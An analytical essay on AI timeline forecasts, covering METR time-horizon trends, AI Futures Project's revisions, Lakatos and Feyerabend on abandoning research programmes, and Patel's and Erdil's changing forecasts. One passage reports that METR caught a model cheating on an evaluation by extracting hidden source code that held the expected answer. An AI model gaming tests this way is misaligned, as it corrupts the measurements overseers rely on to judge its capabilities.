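The forecast behind the scenario relied on METR's time horizons. METR gives models a set of mostly software tasks, estimates how long each takes a human expert, and reads the horizons off a fitted curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of that time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR measured GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% chance of success and 25 minutes at 80%. With the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, these figures imply about a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task.

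METR first reported that horizons were doubling about every seven months. The pace has increased since then. The first three rows below use estimates by Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, and the last uses the figure that Faisal gives for METR's November update:

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend, as of August 2025 | about 210 days | 3.3-fold |
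| 2024 | about 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, up to August | about 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

METR revised its set of tasks in early 2026, and the trend was faster on the new set than on the old one.

Horizon length depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks, compared with a forecast of about 4 times. On tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, horizons seem to be a half to a third as long as on METR's set. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 20 equals more than a year of progress, so two honest forecasters can be a year apart because they have different tasks in mind.

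Cheating adds to the uncertainty. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

The tests are also running out of hard tasks. This shortage already made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 very uncertain. Kinniment and colleagues use longer tasks in their November update, but they still describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in its title. Timing experts on tasks that take weeks is expensive, and estimating their times instead adds another source of error.

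### The accelerating curve

In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a critique of the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*. One version of the model extended METR's trend with a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. titotal argued that this curve had little evidence to support it, fitted earlier horizons poorly, and produced early dates almost regardless of the data.

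The mathematics supports the last complaint. If the first doubling takes T months, the next takes 0.9T, then 0.81T, and so on. Infinitely many doublings therefore take T ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 10T months in total. If T is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its initial length.

Suppose a superhuman coder needs a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. The table compares a starting horizon of 15 minutes with one of 15 seconds:

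| Starting horizon | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 seconds | 69 months | 36 months |
| Extra time for the weaker model | 27 months | 8 months |

Starting from a model 60 times worse delays the accelerating forecast by only eight months. The curve looks like a fitted result, but it functions as a hard core in Lakatos's sense, because observations of today's horizon can hardly change it.

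Lifland and his co-authors accepted some of the criticism and corrected errors in the model, which Lifland gave as one reason for moving his AGI median from 2031 to 2033. But they still assumed acceleration, because an AI that could complete tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. That is a fair argument that the trend must bend upwards at some point, if such an AI is possible, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins or why each doubling should be 10% faster.

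Doubling times have shortened since then, which is evidence for some acceleration, but a single bend in the curve around 2024, when reasoning models arrived, would also explain most of the shortening. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) still listed disagreement about the curve among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons.

### How the medians moved

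The forecasters use several milestones, and mixing them up makes changes in their forecasts look larger or smaller than they are. They define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An *Automated Coder* is an AI for which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* meets the same test for all AI research, and the company would also prefer it to a team of the world's best researchers working without AI.

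| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons they gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 | New timelines models, and for Kokotajlo the slowdown in pretraining |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: discussion with Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and a trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down |
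| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than the scenario; early results from a new model |
| December 2025–January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
| December 2025–January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | The same |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | A faster METR trend and strong new models |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New measures based on coding speed and revenue |
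| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

In the nine months after publication, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved about two and a half years later, a much faster shift than Musk's, whose deadline slipped by about a year each year. If the table ended in January 2026, Kokotajlo's date would seem to keep receding, but he then moved his forecast for the Automated Coder about two years earlier in eight months. Before 2025, he had kept a median of 2027 for more than two years.

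Revisions in both directions are a good sign, because a forecaster who can tell which way the next revision will go should make it now. Most of the changes also came with reasons that outsiders can inspect. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), for example, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

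METR's data independently support the change to the doubling time. The change to the requirement has much less support, since nobody has observed which horizon an Automated Coder needs. It was a judgement based on how impressive a model seemed, and it happened to move the date in the same direction as the data.

The ranges are more informative than the medians, and they make these two forecasters easier to score against each other than most in this debate. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by January 2027 and a 90% chance that it would arrive by April 2030. Lifland's corresponding dates were June 2027 and October 2070. Kokotajlo therefore gave a 10% chance that there would be no such system by April 2030, and Lifland gave nearly 50%. If none has arrived by then, the result will favour Lifland's forecast by almost 5 to 1.

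### Changes to the grading

In February 2026 AI Futures Project compared its AI 2027 scenario with what had happened and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging the 15 individual predictions would have given 75%, but seven of them concerned computing resources, so it was sensible to average by category, even though this lowered the project's own score.

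One critic pointed out that the average hid a much worse result for AI's *uplift* to research (how much it speeds up the work), which the scenario depends on. Uplift had advanced at only 17% of the predicted pace. The graders attributed most of this shortfall to having overestimated uplift when they wrote the scenario.

By August they put the overall pace at roughly 70% to 90%. Part of the increase may be real, but they had also removed predictions whose dates had passed, including benchmark scores for mid-2025 and computing resources for late 2025. In one large miss among the benchmarks, the scenario had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Computing resources had been mostly on pace, so the removed predictions weren't all failures.

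Dropping expired predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but it makes the new figure a poor grade for the whole scenario, because a prediction that failed in 2025 still failed. The choice of figure also changes the projected dates. The scenario has coding fully automated about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 months, until late 2027, and at 90% it would take 23 months, until early 2027. Dropping the predictions added no testable content and reduced accountability for earlier misses. Grading the same list in both months would have shown how much of the improvement came from AI progress. To their credit, the graders kept the forecast that had gone worst, about AI's prominence in public opinion, though they wondered whether they had chosen the wrong survey.

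#### The corrected graph

AI 2027 came with a graph of time horizons. In August 2025, readers of tdo's post noticed that the graph's accelerating line reached four hours at 80% reliability by the end of the year, while GPT-5's time horizon was 25 minutes. One of them called this strong evidence against the model.

The February grading reports that the graph contained an error. Horizons had grown at 0.66 times the pace predicted by the published line. But they closely matched the actual model's prediction, growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run among those that produced a superhuman coder in March 2027.

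The correction is less suspicious than it sounds, because the model already existed in April 2025 and wasn't tuned to the new data. But the graders chose which run to call typical after they knew the results. The published graph was also the one readers could see and dispute, so 0.66 should stand as the grade for the public prediction. The corrected line is useful for testing the model from now on. It adds a risky prediction that the 80% horizon will reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026.

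The prediction will probably fail. METR's headline figure in November was about one working week, but that figure uses the easier 50% standard. If the 80% horizon is still about 5.5 times shorter, as it was for GPT-5, the best models can manage about seven hours at 80%. They would need four more doublings, which would take more than a year at the current rate.

#### Coding speed and revenue

In August the forecasters added two ways to date the Automated Coder. The simpler one starts with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂19, or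 about 4.2, doublings. That takes about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

The inputs are very uncertain:

| Uplift today | Doubling time of the excess | Time needed from August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Kokotajlo's median) | 5 months | 21 months |
| 4 (average in a survey of Anthropic's staff) | 5 months | 13 months |
| 1.04 (the low end of a METR study) | 5 months | 44 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months (from the surveys, adjusted for an unusually strong model) | 15 months |

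Even so, this change added the most testable content of the four. People disagree about which time horizon would amount to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon would, but an uplift of 20 has a fairly clear meaning. Researchers can also measure uplift by experiment instead of asking staff how much faster they feel. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a training script. Participants using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. The pilot covers a single task and does not compare either model with unaided work, but larger trials of this kind could show whether uplift grows as the forecasters expect.

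Revenue is easier to observe but harder to interpret, because companies can increase it by changing their prices or running more chips for customers, without improving their models. The forecasters extend the relation between a leading company's revenue and its models' general capability, then guess how much revenue would correspond to an Automated Coder.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is modest evidence at best, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods, and all three follow the same general improvement in AI. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, though they say Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters. Each forecaster also decides how much weight each method gets, which creates a new way to absorb a failure. If horizons fall short of the forecast,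 a forecaster can move weight to revenue. Publishing the weights in advance and grading each method separately would prevent that.

#### Going as fast as technically feasible

The forecasters also announced that their future dates would be based on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Their earlier documents had implied that their dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but in practice some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none.

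This made the forecasts clearer but reduced their testable content. If 2027 ends without the predicted systems, the forecasters can answer that someone held development back. The condition isn't ad hoc, because they added it before any miss and it fits a model of technical progress. It could still become an excuse, depending on what they accept as a slowdown. Everyone would notice a treaty or an industry-wide pause, but outsiders could hardly check a claim that one company had quietly delayed a training run, and almost any company could have gone a little faster. The November forecast has a better version of the condition, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but it still needs a threshold, such as a public pause of at least three months by a leading developer.

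### The revision of November 2026

METR's report that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace produced the largest change yet. Lorica (2026) recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team spent 11 weeks investigating, interviewed roughly 15 employees and was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's contribution alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, based on METR attributing about 80% of the acceleration to AI (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). They judged this five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

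The forecasters' August model had failed badly. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The forecasters reported the failure themselves and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion.

One of their new estimates keeps the old model but discards every simulated future that doesn't match METR's figure. The remaining ones have a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. Because they were selected to match METR's result, that result can't also support the model. The estimate also relies heavily on the model's most extreme runs. Suppose Kokotajlo had thought there was a 10% chance that the model was seriously wrong, and that such a speed-up was 50% likely if it was and 4% likely if it wasn't. After seeing the speed-up, he should raise that 10% to (0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.04), or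 58%. The model would then be more likely wrong than right, and a poor basis for forecasting to the month.

The forecasters also used simpler extrapolations. Those based on AI's skill at choosing experiments and on the share of Anthropic's research that AI carries out gave dates in the second half of 2027, and one based on staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. But these share much of their evidence. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. The same calculation puts AI's contribution at only about 1.3 if it uses METR's figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models.

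The measures also contradict each other. Reality is five months ahead of the scenario on research speed, but probably more than a year behind on 80% time horizon. The forecasters had reduced their reliance on time horizons in August, for reasons they published before this conflict appeared, so they weren't trying to escape it. We still need an explanation of how AI could be speeding up research so much while finishing long tasks so unreliably. Perhaps researchers get most of the benefit from short tasks they can check quickly, which would fit the very long time horizons on easily checked work. If so, the speed-up should be much smaller in research where checking is slow.

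Others thought the change was late or too large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He suspects that many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, supports him on the direction of the change. Todd reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months and found that nearly everyone, himself included, had been too cautious, and that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic. On that evidence, Kokotajlo and Lifland's long shift to later dates in 2025 was at least partly a mistake.

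The November forecast is risky, which is to its credit, and its date is close. Its weakness is that the milestone is hard to check. The Automated Coder and the Superhuman AI Researcher are both defined by what a company would rather give up, and no company is likely to run that experiment. The forecasters could make the result easier to judge by publishing the research speed-up they expect METR to find at Anthropic in mid-2027, and the speed-up below which they would push the date back again.

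## Deciding when to abandon a programme

A forecaster who has recorded every miss still has to decide whether to abandon the programme. Lakatos accepted that a programme with a bad record could recover, and he set no limit on how long its supporters might wait.

### Feyerabend's objection and Lakatos's reply

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher at Berkeley and a close friend of Lakatos, thought this omission was fatal. He argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* that Lakatos's standards have practical force only with a time limit, because an apparent decline may be the beginning of a long advance. But Lakatos had rejected the rule that scientists should drop a theory after one failed prediction, since the theory might still succeed. The same objection applies to any time limit, because a programme dropped after ten bad years might have recovered in the eleventh.

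In a 1971 essay, later collected in *Methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos separated judging a programme from advising people what to do about it. He thought a scientist could rationally stay with a degenerating programme, even after a rival had overtaken it, as long as they didn't deny its poor record or deceive themselves about how big a risk they were taking. He added that journals should reject papers from scientists who stay, and that research foundations should refuse them money.

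Feyerabend thought this reply conceded his point. In *Against Method* (1975), he called Lakatos's position anarchism in disguise. According to Motterlini (2013), he described the book as "a long and rather personal letter" to his friend Lakatos, who died in 1974 before writing the response they had planned.

Lakatos's reply gives a scientist very little guidance on whether to abandon a programme. If two people who have worked on a failing programme describe its failures equally frankly, and one leaves while the other stays, he approves of both. He does restrict what they may tell other people. A forecaster may keep working on a failed model but may not tell readers that it was "almost right", a common defence among the experts Tetlock studied.

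Lakatos's advice to journals and foundations is much more definite, but it undermines the permission he gave to scientists, because few people can keep a research programme going without money or publications. Whether funders should follow the advice depends on how often they would cut off a programme that was about to recover. The history of AI contains a famous example of this.

### Symbolic AI and neural networks

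In the introduction to *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used Lakatos's term and called symbolic AI a classic degenerating research programme. Most AI researchers had worked for decades on this approach, in which a program stores facts as symbols and reasons about them with explicit rules. Dreyfus had criticised it since the 1960s.

Dreyfus argued that people rely on practical skill and a background of common sense that nobody can write down as rules. Early programs did well in tiny artificial worlds, such as a simulated table of coloured blocks, and researchers expected to extend them step by step to the real world, but the extensions kept failing. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, predicted in 1967 that most of the problem of artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation, and by 1992 that generation had passed.

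Dreyfus used a looser idea of degeneration than Lakatos did. For him, a programme degenerates when it succeeds in a narrow area and then stalls as researchers try to broaden it, whether or not anyone makes excuses for the failure. His version is easier to apply because it requires only a list of what hasn't worked.

Strom and Darden replied in 1996 with "Is artificial intelligence a degenerating program?", a review of the book for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The answer depends on what we take the programme's hard core to be. Dreyfus's verdict has held up well if the hard core is that hand-written rules are enough for general intelligence, but it was wrong if the hard core is that symbolic methods can keep solving hard problems. A year after the review, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using search and rules for evaluating positions, and mathematicians now depend on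 symbolic proof checkers to trust proofs that AI has found.

In the same introduction, Dreyfus thought that neural networks, which had recently come back into fashion, were probably just getting their own chance to fail. He was badly wrong about this rival to the leading programme, though he had been largely right about the leading programme itself.

Neural networks had already survived one such verdict. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple network that learned to classify patterns, and the US Navy told reporters to expect machines that would walk, talk and be conscious. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such networks could not do. The best-known limitation concerns a unit that has to switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit multiplies the inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and switches on if the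 total exceeds a threshold t. It would have to meet these conditions:

- With neither input on, it stays off, so t is at least 0.
- With either input on alone, it switches on, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t.
- With both on, it stays off, so w₁ + w₂ is at most t.

The second condition makes w₁ + w₂ greater than 2t. Since t isn't negative, the sum is greater than t, which contradicts the third condition, so no choice of weights will work.

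An extra layer solves the problem. It contains a unit that switches on only when both inputs are on, and the network subtracts twice that unit's output from the total. Minsky and Papert knew that networks with more layers could do more, but they suspected that studying them would be "sterile", and nobody had a good way to train them. Many researchers and funders moved to symbolic AI, though their book was not the only reason.

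Someone applying Lakatos's standard in 1975 would have called neural networks degenerating. That would have been a fair description of the record, since the grand predictions had failed and hardly any new ones had come true, but it wouldn't have shown that the approach had no future. Minsky and Papert had proved their results only for simple networks, and their pessimism about deeper ones was a guess. Paul Werbos had already described the missing training method, *backpropagation*, in his 1974 doctoral thesis, but almost nobody noticed. Backpropagation starts from the error in the output and works back through the layers to find how each weight should change. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made it famous in 1986, but neural networks went through another unpopular period before computers and datasets became large enough for AlexNet's success in 2012.

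A ten-year limit set in 1969 would have ended the neural network programme in 1979, and even a 40-year limit would have ended it before AlexNet. But this history is a poor argument for waiting indefinitely. People retell it because neural networks recovered, and most failed programmes leave no such story. Astronomers who kept looking for the planet Vulcan, for example, never found it.

### Accepting a programme and pursuing it

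In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished *accepting* a programme, which means treating its claims as if they were true, from *pursuing* it, which means working on it to see where it leads. He thought we should accept the programme that has solved the most important problems so far, but that it can be rational to pursue a weaker one if it is improving faster. In the early nineteenth century, for example, the new atomic theory explained less than established chemistry did, but its rapid progress made it worth pursuing.

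We can stop relying on a programme's forecasts without telling everybody to stop working on it, which removes much of the force of Feyerabend's objection. A time limit on that reliance does little harm if it turns out to be too short, because people can rely on the programme again once it recovers.

Laudan's rule for pursuit would still have wrongly ruled out neural networks in 1975, when they had neither a strong record nor fast progress. A better reason to continue was that their supporters could name the obstacle, which was the lack of a way to train several layers. If they found one, anyone could check whether the networks overcame the limits that Minsky and Papert had proved. There is much less reason to work on a programme whose supporters can't say what is holding it back.

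The right decision also depends on who is making it:

- **A funder** can spread the risk. Suppose a stalled programme has a 3% chance of recovering and would then repay its grant a hundredfold. The expected return is three times the grant, although the money will probably be lost. A funder who supports 30 such programmes, with independent chances, has a 60% chance that at least one recovers. Lakatos's advice to refuse money is therefore too strict for small grants, but sensible when a degenerating programme asks for most of the budget.
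- **A researcher** has only one career, so the same odds look much worse. But people differ in their skills and in how much risk they can bear, and a field benefits if a few of them pursue unpopular ideas. A researcher can do so while using the leading programme's methods for everyday work.
- **A policymaker** often can't wait to find out which programme to accept, because a law or a safeguard may take years to prepare. The useful question is which measures are worth their cost given how likely each programme is to be right.

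In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Patel (2026) asked Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI until it surpasses every human expert. Erdil put the chance of one before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Suppose a safeguard would prevent a given loss if the explosion happened and would otherwise be useless. At 20%, the safeguard is worth having if the loss is more than five times its cost, and at 50%, if the loss is more than twice its cost. The policymaker therefore has to settle the disagreement only for safeguards that would prevent a loss of between two and five times their cost. Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed that society needs a plan either way.

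Mowshowitz applies the same thinking to timing. He rejects any plan that needs more time than an intelligence explosion in 2027 would allow, and any plan that fails if nothing dramatic happens that year.

### Patel and Erdil on the same evidence

Patel and Erdil both had long timelines in 2025. By the end of November 2026 they had seen the same proofs in mathematics and the same METR report on Anthropic, and one had changed his mind far more than the other. Their milestones differ, so the dates in this table are only roughly comparable:

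| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Erdil | AI can do any job that could be done remotely | About 40 years away |
| March 2025 | Erdil | The same | About 30 years away |
| 2025, interview with Patel | Erdil | AI can do literally all remote work | Around 2045 |
| June 2025 | Patel | AI learns any white-collar job as well as a person does | 2032, at even odds |
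| December 2025 | Patel | AGI, such as AI able to do 95% of knowledge-work jobs | A decade or two away |
| 13 November 2026 | Patel | AI at least matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| 27 November 2026 | Erdil | Full automation | 2040 |

#### Patel's change of mind

Patel (2025) based his long timelines on *continual learning*, the ability to keep improving at a job through experience. Language models start afresh in each session, so he compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next. In June he gave even odds that AI would handle a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. A human-level AI video editor, for instance, would understand his preferences after six months.

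Kokotajlo replied in a comment on the essay that he thought once AI could do the work of excellent programmers, research would speed up so much that continual learning would arrive within the year. Six months later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) rejected this kind of argument. He found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic learning abilities would discover how to build AGI.

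Patel had accepted the argument by November. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. The main new evidence was that models had solved famous mathematical problems by combining persistence with vast knowledge. Patel thinks AI research rewards these strengths even more, because laboratories care whether a method works and can do without a new theory. When critics said that models still couldn't ask powerful questions, he replied that the models had solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability.

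Patel had named learning on the job as his test, and he did not say in either 2025 essay that success in mathematics would change his mind. AI hasn't passed his test. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that GPT-6 still "can't be my video editor". He has therefore kept his claim about what models lack, but he has dropped the claim that the gap prevents them from automating research.

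The revision isn't ad hoc, because METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled supports it independently and the new forecast is very risky. The new forecast also contradicts one of his earlier predictions. In December 2025 he had defended some moving of the goalposts, because AI kept passing tests that people had thought sufficient for AGI but still couldn't do most jobs. He expected to say in 2030 that AGI still needed "X, Y, and Z". Almost any success would have been compatible with that open-ended list, so replacing it with a definite claim about 2030 made his position much easier to test.

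Some of his other evidence is weaker. He cites an OpenAI report that the heaviest tenth of AI users among its researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer. That shows how much they used the agents, not how much faster the research went. Anthropic says Claude "leads" more than 26% of its research work, up from under 1% in February, but that figure depends on what the company counts as leading.

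#### Erdil's smaller change

Erdil admitted in March 2025 that he had been too pessimistic in 2023 about mathematics and revenue. On the Epoch AI podcast, he and Barnett discussed why Erdil had shortened his forecast only from 40 years to 30. Erdil considered revenue the more informative surprise because few people earn a living by proving theorems. He also saw much slower progress in *agency*, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it as circumstances change. For example, Claude had information from online guides on how to get through a cave in a Pokémon game, but took about 72 hours to get out.

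Matthew Barnett asked whether Erdil should "update all the way", since his revisions all seemed to go in the same direction. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised often enough to show a bias. That was reasonable at the time. The table contains three moves, all towards earlier dates. If each move were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time. One or two more moves towards earlier dates would make his answer much harder to accept.

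Erdil had discounted mathematics before the proofs of 2026, so his small response to them is not an evasion. But in the 2025 interview with Patel, he also said it was remarkable that models with so much knowledge had produced no interesting combination of ideas from different fields. Patel now cites many mathematical results of that kind. Erdil can still argue that agency matters more, but he has lost one of his reasons for thinking that the models weren't creative.

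His main remaining reason is that research depends on computation. He thinks much of the past progress in software came from having more chips for experiments, so automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might soon run out of easy gains. He can fairly respond to evidence that AI research is speeding up by asking how long the acceleration would last if the supply of chips stopped growing.

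Patel had asked in that interview what would prove the long-timeline view wrong. Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's co-founder, answered that it would be a substantial update if AI could finish an arbitrary new game from the online store Steam, without guides or earlier versions to learn from. He also named OpenAI reaching $500 billion in revenue. Erdil had just used Steam games as an example of how far AI had to go, but he didn't adopt Besiroglu's test. In November 2026 he predicted that AI would be able to beat any game on Steam by the following year, and still gave 2040 as his median. We would therefore learn little about his forecast from success in 2027, which he already expects, but failure would be evidence for later dates.

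### What forecasters can fix in advance

Neither Patel nor Erdil had written down how much a particular result would change his forecast. They could do so now, and a simple calculation would show whether the planned changes were consistent with each man's current forecast. Suppose Erdil, who gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 about a 20% chance, thinks AI is 80% likely to pass the Steam test in 2027. If a pass would raise his 20% to 22%, a failure has to lower it to 12%, because 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 12 = 20. A forecaster who would raise the figure after a pass but leave it unchanged after a failure should raise it now.

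A condition for giving up a claim needs a date and a threshold too. For example, Patel might commit to returning to dates in the late 2030s if METR finds at the end of 2027 that Anthropic is improving no faster than it was in 2026. He should promise only to stop making the claim, so that he can keep investigating it. A neural-network researcher who promised in 1970 to quit after ten years without a good training method would have quit in 1980 if they hadn't heard of the one Werbos found in 1974. A promise only to stop telling funders that success was near would have done no damage, because the researcher could have kept working.

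Rival forecasters can also agree on a test and on who will judge it, as Marcus and Brundage did for their bet. Finding a test on which they expect different results is harder. One of Patel's measures of general progress is how quickly AI masters an unfamiliar video game, but Erdil expects AI to beat such games soon, so games wouldn't distinguish their forecasts. A test of Erdil's doubt about chips would. A laboratory could give AI researchers a fixed amount of computation for a year and measure whether each improvement in training efficiency came faster than the one before. Kokotajlo and Patel should expect the improvements to accelerate, and Erdil should expect them to slow down. Only a few companies could run the experiment, and they would need an outside evaluator to publish the result whichever side it favoured.

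The third commitment is to limit unexplained revisions. In April 2026, AI Futures Project tentatively planned to update its forecasts every quarter and explain each change. The next update was delayed until August because the team was finishing another scenario, and METR's report prompted an unscheduled update in November. Lifland and colleagues put the old forecast beside the new one, so readers could see that Kokotajlo had recently given only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

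Forecasters could also say how many months of a change each reason accounts for. If a date moves by two years and the stated reasons explain only six months, the other 18 months come from a change of mood or an unwritten assumption. A forecaster might promise to leave no more than a quarter of any change unexplained, and to widen the range of dates whenever the unexplained part is larger. Erdil's forecasts for remote work would have exceeded that limit in 2025. His forecast of 30 years pointed to about 2055, but he told Patel the same year that it would be around 2045, and he didn't explain the ten-year difference.
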